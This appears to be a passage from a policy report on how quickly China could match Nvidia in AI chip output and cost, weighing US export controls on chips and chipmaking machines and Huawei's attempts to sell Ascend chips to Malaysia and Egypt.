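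These dates are based on one company's experience, ASML's. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as its attempt to make EUV light from xenon before it switched to tin. China also has former ASML engineers, second-hand parts and a government willing to invest without knowing whether it will make a profit. But ASML had the world's best optics and laser companies as suppliers and TSMC as a test partner, while Chinese foundries have been reluctant to try domestic lithography machines. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's progress. In March 2026 he predicted that it would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. Low and colleagues point out that ASML's own EUV machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

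In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it says contains 90 per cent Chinese parts. It promised a commercial version in three to five years. The prototype produces 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), whereas machines in commercial factories need hundreds. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that a Chinese DUV machine caused excitement a few years ago, but that he has yet to hear of it in mass production. Besides a light source, a lithography machine needs mirrors and positioning systems of comparable quality.

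### What past industries suggest

The time other subsidised industries took to catch up gives an estimate that uses no data about Huawei or its memory supply. Japanese memory makers took the lead five or six years after starting their main push, and Korean ones after eight to ten. BOE needed about 15 years in displays, and TSMC about 31 in logic chips. If China took as long, counting from October 2022, when the United States cut it off from the best AI chips, it would draw level in about 2028, 2031, 2037 or 2053 respectively.

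The starting date makes a big difference. If China's push began in 2014, when it set up its Big Fund, the Japanese and Korean timetables have already ended and BOE's would end in 2029.

Averaging only the successes would also be a mistake. Only four of the nine memory, display and foundry cases compared earlier clearly reached parity or the lead, although some of the others may still do so. Nine cases, chosen partly because they are well documented, can't support a precise probability.

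The slowest cases are probably the most relevant. AI chips use advanced logic, a field in which TSMC took three decades to gain the lead, even though it could buy any machine on the market. The histories are good evidence that parity within five years would be exceptional, but they are little help in judging whether it would come in 2035 or 2045.

### Cost parity, output parity and a sufficient supply

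Huawei will probably take longer to match Nvidia's costs than to reach a tenth of its output, and perhaps longer than to match its output. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of Nvidia's chips doubled about every five years, much more slowly than their speed, so arithmetic per dollar improved by roughly 41 per cent a year. If Nvidia keeps that pace, Huawei would have to improve its own arithmetic per dollar by 60 per cent a year to close the 3.4-fold price gap in ten years without subsidies or thinner margins. If the true gap in production cost is eightfold, Huawei would need 74 per cent a year. But The Straits Times reported that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent in 2026, citing a shortage of components.

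The learning curve gives another rough date for cost parity. At the central estimate for logic chips, a follower must increase its experience relative to the leader's 30-fold to close a 3.4-fold cost gap. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by about a third each year. If SMIC's experience grew at the same rate, and TSMC gained none at those nodes, a 30-fold increase would take about 12 years, until 2038. SMIC would still be paying for extra printing passes unless it had EUV machines by then, and Low and colleagues put those machines in 2037 at the earliest.

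How soon China could have enough chips depends on what they are for. Huawei already makes enough for a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP. A run ten times larger would take about 430,000 H100s, nearly half of the million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects to be made with Chinese HBM in 2028. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take 4.3 million, between a quarter and a third of Huawei's 2030 output in the optimistic case. Developers could also use chips from earlier years if they could connect them and free them from other work.

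If China instead needs enough chips to match the largest American training runs, the requirement keeps rising. The compute used in those runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire, faster than Huawei's output would grow in most of these projections.

| Milestone | Rough date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run | already reached | Huawei's chips work together reliably |
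| Enough for a 10^28 FLOP run | about 2030 at the earliest | HBM output grows very quickly |
| A tenth of Nvidia's yearly output | 2031 to 2035 | HBM yields improve and SMIC can expand |
| Equal yearly output | 2035 to 2041, or never | Huawei outgrows Nvidia for a decade or more |
| Equal production cost | late 2030s or later | China has EUV machines or a good substitute |

The dates for output assume that Huawei keeps gaining on Nvidia, which it has not yet begun to do.

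### What would change the dates

A working EUV machine would help less at first than its reputation suggests. A one-off improvement that multiplies Huawei's output by k brings parity forward by ln k / (g_F − g_L) years, where g_F and g_L are the continuous annual growth rates of Huawei's and Nvidia's output. If EUV doubled the compute from each wafer, and Huawei was otherwise tripling its output each year while Nvidia doubled its own, parity would come 1.7 years sooner. Low and colleagues also think Chinese foundries could want more than 100 machines a year, whereas ASML sold only tens a year in the early years of EUV.

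The larger benefit of Chinese-made machines, whether EUV or DUV, would be to let SMIC keep expanding. SMIC can currently add capacity at its best node only with imported equipment. Chinese companies make about five advanced DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). If the Netherlands stopped selling advanced DUV machines to China before Chinese companies could make them in quantity, Huawei's growth could stall around the time memory stops being its main constraint.

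Slower growth in American demand would bring parity closer even if Chinese production grew no faster. Morgan Stanley forecasts that worldwide sales of AI chips will rise by about 12 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030. If the price of computation also fell by 24 to 29 per cent a year, as it has in the past, the amount of compute sold would grow only about 1.5-fold a year. If Nvidia grew at that rate, Huawei could reach parity in five years by growing 2.9-fold a year instead of 3.8-fold. If Huawei grew threefold a year, it would reach parity in 4.7 years instead of eight.

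It is unclear whether a slowdown has begun. Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley's wealth management arm, thinks growth in AI spending is starting to slow, according to 杨 in *大摩泼冷水*. Another Morgan Stanley report expects demand for compute to exceed supply for years, according to the news agency ANI in *AI Compute Demand to Outstrip Supply; Market Bifurcation Risk* (2026). Both could be right, since buyers can increase their spending more slowly and still want more chips than Nvidia can make.

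A war, blockade or earthquake that stopped production in Taiwan could close most of the gap at once. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced dies, and if Nvidia lost 90 per cent of its output, its 26-fold lead would shrink to 2.6-fold. But American companies would still have the chips they had already installed. If Nvidia made nothing after 2026 and Huawei tripled its output every year, Huawei's total production from 2026 onwards would not pass Nvidia's 2026 output until 2029. Huawei would probably suffer too. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has been making Huawei's data-centre processors and network switches, which Huawei orders through shell companies.

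AI systems that speed up chip engineering would help both sides, so their effect on when the gap closes is hard to predict. If they added the same amount to both growth rates, the date would not change, because the difference between the rates would stay the same. If they multiplied both rates by 1.5, a follower that was already gaining would catch up in two-thirds of the time, but one that was losing ground would fall behind faster.

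AI may also speed up some parts of the work more than others. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which AI can help write, and Low and colleagues expect better simulations and automated laboratories to reduce the number of physical experiments or speed them up. China is copying a machine that it knows can work, so its engineers can give an AI system a clearer goal than ASML's engineers had in the 1990s. If AI halved the time remaining after 2026, the estimate for Chinese EUV production would move from 2037 to 2039 to 2032 or 2033. But engineers would still have to polish the mirrors and spend months running test wafers through a factory. AI would probably help Huawei sooner with its software, because engineers can test a change in minutes without new machines.

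## Do export controls delay Chinese chipmaking or speed it up?

Export controls both delay Chinese chipmaking and speed it up, and which effect is larger depends on what they cover. Controls on chipmaking machines have probably delayed Chinese chipmaking by years. Controls on finished AI chips help Huawei in the long run by keeping its strongest competitor out of China, but they also deny Chinese developers more compute than Huawei can soon replace.

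### The rules since 2022

BIS, the US export-control bureau, has revised its chip rules nearly every year since 2022. It has mostly tightened them, but in 2025 and early 2026 the Trump administration reopened some sales.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them |
| October 2023 | Extended the chip rule to models that Nvidia had designed to fall outside it |
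| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a chip |
| January 2025 | Issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the next administration declined to enforce |
| April–July 2025 | Blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, then agreed to license them |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers |
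| November 2026 | Restricted the use of advanced chips in data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise almost identical to the banned chips, until BIS banned them too.

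Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, Nvidia's best chip for American customers, has 23.6 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Approval of the H200 for export to China reduced that ratio to 3.54, the same as under the 2022 rule.

Few H200s reached China. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS promised to consider applications case by case, but Nvidia had sold none by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, about ten Chinese companies had licences but were still waiting for chips, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

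Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an illustrative $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. About 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why.

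The rule of 16 November 2026 applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold. By the earlier calculation, they would need about 14 years to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run, so the rule covers customers far smaller than the leading AI developers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries.

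### Losing a supplier, losing a competitor

An export control deprives Chinese buyers of a foreign supplier, but it also removes a competitor of the Chinese companies that make substitutes.

| Controlled product | Who loses a supplier | Who loses a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek | Huawei, Cambricon |
| HBM | Huawei, Cambricon | CXMT, XMC |
| Chipmaking machines | SMIC, CXMT | Toolmakers such as NAURA and SiCarrier |

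Huawei gains from the export controls on chips but loses from those on memory, which help CXMT. CXMT is hurt by the controls on chipmaking machines.

A ban on Nvidia's chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei without restricting Huawei's factories. As those customers run into problems with Huawei's software, its engineers can fix them. The extra orders produce few extra chips at first, because Huawei already can't meet demand, but they let it charge more and plan larger factories with less risk. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's protected home market as giving companies enough demand to cut costs, pay for research and justify bigger plants.

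The memory controls hurt Huawei immediately, because it can't finish a chip without memory. They also gave CXMT a customer that has to accept poor yields. CXMT already owns many of the machines it needs to expand, so these controls could become much less effective within a few years.

Controls on chipmaking machines last longer because they limit both logic dies and memory, and because machines take longest to replace. A Chinese foundry loses spare parts, servicing and some of the know-how that comes with foreign equipment. McGuire says the equipment controls have kept SMIC at 7 nanometres. Chinese toolmakers gain customers, but those customers initially get fewer working chips from each wafer. A TrendForce analyst quoted by Electronics360 expects steady improvement in advanced chips over the next five years rather than a sudden breakthrough.

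The controls on chips and on chipmaking machines therefore depend on each other. Banning chip sales makes a Chinese alternative more profitable, while banning machine sales makes it harder to build. If the United States banned only chip sales, Huawei would have its home market largely to itself, and SMIC could buy ASML's best machines to make Huawei's chips.

The current rules have some of this weakness. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) credits the controls with slowing China but argues that older machines are helping it narrow the gap in AI hardware. McGuire (2025) told Congress that restricting the key inputs to chipmaking was the best way to stop China matching the United States and its allies.

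Controls also work badly when only one country applies them. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, cites a European Commission study that found US chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent and suppliers in other countries took much of the business. Klement concludes that the controls failed, pointing to an 18 per cent rise in China's share of the world chip industry between 2017 and 2023. But that share covers all kinds of chips, most of which the controls do not restrict.

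### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but was back by early December, has long opposed giving up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that supporters of sales argue tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. When Chinese developers have Nvidia chips, they keep writing programs for Nvidia's software, and Huawei has less money to spend on its next chip.

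Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence for this. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so by that measure the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. China is short of compute, and its government would have little reason to turn away that much computing power unless it thought imports would hold back domestic chipmakers. McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a ploy to get better chips. That now looks less likely, because Washington offered better chips and Beijing restricted those too. Chinese officials also had security concerns about the H200, so protecting Huawei may not have been their only reason.

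But the same episode also weakens the case for selling chips to China, because the United States can't keep Chinese developers dependent on chips that Beijing won't let them buy. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, which suggests that Beijing is rationing imports. It can let in enough chips to help its best developers while leaving most of the market to Huawei.

Supporters of sales also point to Chinese companies' growing market share. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a TrendForce projection that domestic companies will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But a rising share can result from falling imports. If China made one million chips and imported another million, its own companies would have half the market. If imports then fell by half, their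 share would rise to two-thirds even if they made no more chips than before.

A survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies in China, gives more direct evidence of substitution. The council questioned 31 companies in July 2026, and 73 per cent said they had lost orders to Chinese competitors because of licensing delays, according to 杨. More than 80 per cent said that Chinese or other foreign suppliers already offered products similar to those awaiting approval. The council lobbies for its members, and the companies came from industries as different as energy and healthcare. Their experience is a good argument against slow licensing of ordinary goods, but it is weak evidence about AI chips, for which Chinese buyers have no equal substitute.

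The argument for selling chips to China has lost support in Washington. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). Harding complained that Chinese companies had obtained leading technology and copied it.

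### The case for denial

McGuire's main argument for denying China advanced chips is that Huawei can't make enough to replace imports. If Nvidia had sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would have gained more compute than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Splitting those chips equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would have given each company 750,000, enough for each to build a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest one operating in December 2025.

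Epoch AI's more recent estimates support the comparison, since three million H200s would be about 3.4 times Huawei's 2026 output. But McGuire assumed China would import that many chips, and actual sales were far smaller. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another think tank, also credits the controls with much of the widening gap between the best American and Chinese chips.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a gap will last. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the technology reaching the United States and continental Europe. They also cite DeepSeek, which reportedly used a few thousand H800s and redesigned its training methods to cope with the slow connections between them. Neither example is close to China's present position. Emigrating mechanics could rebuild a spinning machine from memory,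 which nobody could do with an EUV machine. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the October 2023 rule, so DeepSeek's success shows the importance of a loophole in the rules as well as the skill of its engineers.

Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment in new technology.

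A simple calculation shows how much a ban on chip sales to China would have to speed up Chinese production to backfire. Suppose that Chinese companies make 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Without a ban, their output grows 1.5-fold a year and China also imports three million H200s every year from 2027. If a ban stopped those imports but raised growth to 1.6-fold a year, Chinese developers would have received fewer chips in total than without the ban until 2033. If it made output double every year, they would have received more by 2030. An acceleration that large seems unlikely while memory and chipmaking machines limit production, because more demand for Huawei's chips doesn't relieve either shortage.

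The dates matter because people disagree about when a lead in compute will be most valuable. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats the disagreement as largely one about timelines. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help. If that gave the leading country a decisive advantage, delaying Chinese chipmaking by three or four years could be worthwhile even if it grew faster afterwards. Anthropic also argues that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China does the same. If AI progresses gradually, as Huang expects, the long-run effect on Chinese chipmaking matters more.

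### A count of stock-market listings

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that US controls had helped China remove weak points in its supply chain. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* traces the finding to Morgan Stanley data published by the South China Morning Post. The bank examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About a fifth of the 2026 listings were companies working on products that China depends on foreigners for, up from less than a tenth in 2022. Nineteen of the 21 such companies in 2026 worked mainly in or around the chip supply chain. Under a broader definition, the share of new listings that contributed to self-sufficiency rose from 41 to 60 per cent.

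These figures are good evidence that Chinese investors are funding replacements for foreign technology, but poor evidence that the controls caused this. Companies usually list many years after they are founded. CXMT listed in July 2026 but was founded in 2016, six years before the controls on AI chips began. Chinese regulators also decide which companies may list, and they favour strategic industries, so the change may partly reflect which companies they approved.

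The headline also implies that a company has solved a problem once it raises money to work on it. A toolmaker can go public without having a machine that SMIC would want to use. TechRadar goes further and suggests that China may no longer need American hardware, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's inability to meet demand at home.

A better test would follow many products over time and compare those the United States restricted with similar ones it did not restrict. The studies of Chinese solar subsidies compared cities in a similar way, but Morgan Stanley's count includes no such comparison.

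### What would China have done without the controls?

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that China adopted a national chip policy in 2014. It set up its Big Fund the same year. According to CSIS, chip self-sufficiency went from an aim of industrial policy to a top national security priority with Xi Jinping's personal attention in 2018 and 2019, when the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE and then restricted Huawei.

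The size of the Big Fund is a rough check on whether the controls led the state to spend more. Its first two phases, in 2014 and 2019, each came to about 0.2 per cent of China's GDP in the year they began. The third, in 2024, came to about 0.25 per cent, a modest increase. Provincial spending is probably much larger and could have changed more.

The controls had a clearer effect on companies. Huawei had little reason to build factories until the United States stopped TSMC from making Huawei's best chips. By 2024 Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment. Equipment spending also rose across China's chip industry, by more than 53 per cent in early 2025, even as total investment in chips fell slightly, according to The Cipher Brief.

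Older kinds of chips give some idea of what China can do without controls, because the United States has mostly not restricted them. CSIS reports that Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and now makes up about half the world total. China has done nothing comparable in advanced logic chips, where the controls are strictest. This suggests the controls have slowed China more than they have sped it up. However, advanced chips are also harder to make, and fear of future controls encouraged some Chinese companies to buy older chips at home.

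SMIC's history allows a cruder estimate of the delay. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it. SMIC reached 7-nanometre-class production about five years after TSMC. If it had received EUV machines and stayed five years behind TSMC, it would have been using them to make 5-nanometre chips by about 2025. Low and colleagues expect China to do that with Chinese-made EUV machines between 2037 and 2039, which implies a delay of 12 to 14 years. The delay to the chips themselves is shorter, because SMIC can make fairly similar ones on DUV machines.

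The Chinese state newspaper article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes analysts on both effects. One expects the end of H200 sales to speed up China's move to domestic chips. Another says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck and that the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models could last for quite some time.

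### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody has published a reliable count of the Nvidia chips that have reached China illegally. Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the number still an open question after the hearing.

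Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 the United States will have six times as much compute as Chinese firms can use, and that the lead would be 12-fold if the US government stopped smuggling, enforced its limits on renting and withdrew the H200 licences. Those measures would therefore remove about half of Chinese firms' compute, so smuggled, rented and licensed foreign chips would together provide roughly as much as everything else the firms have, including their stock of domestic chips.

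The foreign chips would equal about a twelfth of the compute in the United States. If the United States had 40 million H100-equivalents, an illustrative figure, the foreign chips would come to 3.3 million, or three times what Chinese companies will make in 2026. Comparisons of Huawei's output with Nvidia's therefore understate how much compute Chinese developers have and how much they could lose if the United States enforced its existing rules.

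### As Chinese chips improve

A ban on any particular chip matters less once China can make something as good. The Ascend 950 already has more than three times the H20's 8-bit speed. In 2025, Huawei scheduled the Ascend 960, which would match the H200's speed, for the end of 2027, but in September 2026 it brought the first version forward to early 2027. Once that chip is widely available, a ban on the H200 would limit how many chips China can get, but not how good they are. The number will matter for some years, because Huawei will still make far fewer chips than its customers want.

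Suppose Chinese firms get an amount of compute D from domestic chips and F from foreign ones, and the United States has U. The American lead is U / (D + F) if China keeps its foreign chips and U / D if it loses them. Cutting them off therefore multiplies the lead by

1 + F / D.

If foreign and domestic chips provide equal amounts of computing power, the lead doubles. If domestic chips provide four times as much as foreign ones, it grows by only a quarter.

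Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 follow this pattern. In its permissive scenario, Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces and extends its controls. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Growth of China's own chip production | US lead, permissive policy | US lead, strict policy | Foreign share of Chinese compute, permissive policy |
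|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5-fold | 17-fold | about 70% |
| Strong | 3-fold | 5-fold | about 40% |

Strict controls more than triple the American lead if Chinese production grows slowly, but raise it by only about two-thirds if production grows quickly.

The worst case for strict controls is that they backfire, causing strong growth in China when a permissive policy would have kept growth weak. Even then, the table shows that the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, and strict controls would give it a larger lead in the years before than a permissive policy would.

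The two outcomes would, however, give the United States very different amounts of leverage. About 70 per cent of China's compute would depend on American permission under the permissive policy, and almost none under the strict one. The best argument for allowing access is therefore that it preserves this leverage. Renting chips does so better than selling them, because the United States could withdraw rented chips quickly, whereas a chip already in a Chinese data centre keeps working after sales stop. Beijing also understands that access could be cut off, which gives it another reason to limit how much its companies rely on American compute.

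Controls on machines will probably stay useful for longer, then lose their value more suddenly. A DUV machine that can't reliably make 7-nanometre chips is of little use on SMIC's best production line, so gradual progress by Chinese toolmakers may hardly weaken the controls for years. Once a Chinese machine works well enough and its maker can build it in quantity, a ban on ASML's machines would mainly reduce ASML's sales. The United States and the Netherlands would therefore gain more from tightening the rules on DUV machines now, when Chinese companies make about five advanced ones a year, than from doing so in the 2030s.

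## What if subsidised AI chips are sold abroad?

Most countries make no advanced AI chips, so they buy them from American companies and accept the conditions attached. G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems to keep its access to American technology. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42 and its Saudi counterpart, HUMAIN, in November 2025. Belfield's proposed chips agreement also relies on access to American chips as an incentive.

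A second supplier would weaken this leverage even if it sold very little, because a buyer with another offer can ask Washington for better terms.

### What a buyer compares

Buyers will accept the conditions on American chips as long as these are less of a burden than switching to other chips. The conditions can be demanding. The November 2026 rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers. The Commerce Department may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

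Suppose a buyer needs a certain amount of computing done. Let P be the price of enough chips to do it, T the number of months before they are running, v the value of a month's use, and C the cost of the supplier's conditions and of any penalties for choosing that supplier. The buyer prefers Nvidia (N) to Huawei (H) if

C_N < (P_H − P_N) + v × (T_H − T_N) + C_H.

The right-hand side is the most the United States can ask for. P includes performance, because a buyer of slower chips needs more of them.

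A government that wants the equivalent of 1,000 Nvidia B300s would pay about $40 million for the B300s themselves. This example assumes that Huawei would deliver six months later than Nvidia, that each month of delay would cost the government $2 million, and that the government values the risk of American penalties for buying from Huawei at $10 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, the government would need 6,750 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, costing $135 million, to match the B300s' peak arithmetic performance, but only 2,000, costing $40 million, to match their memory bandwidth.

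| What the government needs | Price of Huawei's chips | Cost of Huawei's delay | Risk of US penalties | Most that US conditions can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, mainly for training | $135m | $12m | $10m | $117m |
| Memory bandwidth, for running models | $40m | $12m | $10m | $22m |
| Memory bandwidth, with a 30% Huawei discount | $28m | $12m | $10m | $10m |
| The same discount and no delay | $28m | none | $10m | less than nothing |

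With the discount and no delay, the government would choose Huawei even if American chips came with no conditions. The discount would cost China $12 million and reduce what the United States could ask for by the same amount. The United States could offset this by subsidising Nvidia's chips equally or by getting them delivered sooner.

The results for running models depend heavily on software. If Huawei's software used only three-quarters as much of the available bandwidth as Nvidia's, the government would need about 2,670 Ascends, and the limit without a discount would rise from $22 million to $35 million. The $10 million for penalties is the least certain figure, because a buyer can only guess what Washington would do.

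### Offers to Malaysia and Egypt

By August 2026 Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. In 2025 it offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but they were its second-best model because it couldn't make enough 910Cs. Huawei has also promoted the 950DT in South Korea and is considering selling it in Latin America.

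Malaysia seemed close to buying Huawei's AI chips in May 2025. A deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China's AI Reach* (2025). Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, according to the Taipei Times.

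In September 2026 Malaysia was again leaning towards Huawei, for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project using the 910C. It had signed nothing, and the number of chips was unclear, according to TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (2026). If half the budget went on chips at $20,000 each, Malaysia could buy about 12,000.

Reports disagree about why Malaysia might use Huawei chips. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) points to Huawei's steep discounts during a worldwide memory shortage. TNW says the reason is data, not price. The project is meant to keep government information, including military and intelligence material, inside Malaysia, and the US Cloud Act lets American courts demand data that US technology companies hold overseas. But that law is a reason to avoid American cloud companies, not American chips.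 Telekom Malaysia, the state-linked operator, could run the project on its own Nvidia chips, as it does with its present AI service. Price, or Telekom Malaysia's existing partnership with Huawei, may therefore matter more than TNW suggests.

Huawei offered Egypt's government 1,408 Ascend 950DTs for training and another 600 chips, either 950DTs or older 910Bs, for running models, all within 12 months. This would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced chips, according to Adeli (2026) in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*. Stan estimates that the whole order is equivalent to a few hundred top Nvidia processors. If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, their combined peak 4-bit speed would match that of about 300 Nvidia B300s, or one in every 20,000 chips that Nvidia will make in 2026.

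The US State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo in September. A week after Xi arrived, Vodafone, the African data-centre company Cassava and the Egyptian engineering company Elsewedy signed a $1 billion deal for an AI data centre in Egypt using Nvidia technology. Lee puts its capacity at 200 megawatts, while Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, puts its initial capacity at 20 megawatts.

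The 20-megawatt figure fits the price better. If each B300 needs two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts would power 10,000 chips, which would cost about $400 million to buy. Enough chips to use 200 megawatts would cost $4 billion. Even the 20-megawatt centre would have roughly 30 times the computing power Huawei offered in its bid.

Egypt could still buy from Huawei, because the Nvidia centre is a commercial venture and Huawei's bid was to build government data centres. But that bid, worth perhaps $40 million in chips, was enough to make the State Department look for a better offer.

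### Warnings and sales packages

The United States has tried to make it riskier to buy Huawei's chips and easier to buy American ones. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break US export rules, then reworded the guidance, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). US officials have also told Malaysia they worry about Huawei equipment handling intelligence that other governments share with the country.

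Some Trump administration officials took Malaysia's retreat in 2025 as proof that the warning had worked. Sixteen months later Malaysia was considering the same chip, though no government had yet publicly defied the guidance. The warning deters buyers only while they expect Washington to act on it. If Malaysia bought Ascends and suffered no penalty, other governments would have less reason to fear one.

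David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, used the 2025 episode to justify repealing the AI Diffusion Rule (Fortune, 2025). He was, in effect, arguing for reducing C_N. But the November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore still import Nvidia chips without a licence, but Telekom Malaysia could not. The rule may reduce smuggling to China, but it adds a licensing burden to American chips for the kind of state-backed buyer that Huawei is courting.

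Washington is also promoting sales directly. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The Commerce Department is setting up a centre as the main national gateway for AI exports, described in the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). In November it selected 33 export packages from groups of companies. From 30 November, companies could apply for help with particular foreign sales, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

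Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the programme will approve deals that companies would have made anyway, which would add nothing to American influence. Government help is more likely to make a difference in countries like Egypt, where orders are small and buyers need finance, than in the Gulf, where companies already compete to sell.

### Huawei has few chips to spare

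Huawei can't meet demand in China, so every Ascend chip it exports is one that a Chinese developer doesn't get. Huawei had trouble getting 910Cs to customers for much of 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). DeepSeek's order of 160,000 chips is about 80 times the size of the Egyptian bid.

The shortage also makes Ascends less attractive abroad. If Huawei's 60 per cent price rise for the 950DT applied to the example's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, the 2,000 chips for running models would cost $64 million instead of $40 million. The United States could then impose conditions costing up to $46 million, about twice as much as before.

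However, Beijing may allow some chip exports for diplomatic reasons. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a state-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. The 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid are about 0.13 per cent of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Exporting 5 per cent of that output would supply 37 projects of that size. But one buyer wanting the arithmetic speed of 10,000 B300s would need 67,500 Ascends, nearly all of those exports. China could therefore compete for small orders from governments years before it could supply a company like G42.

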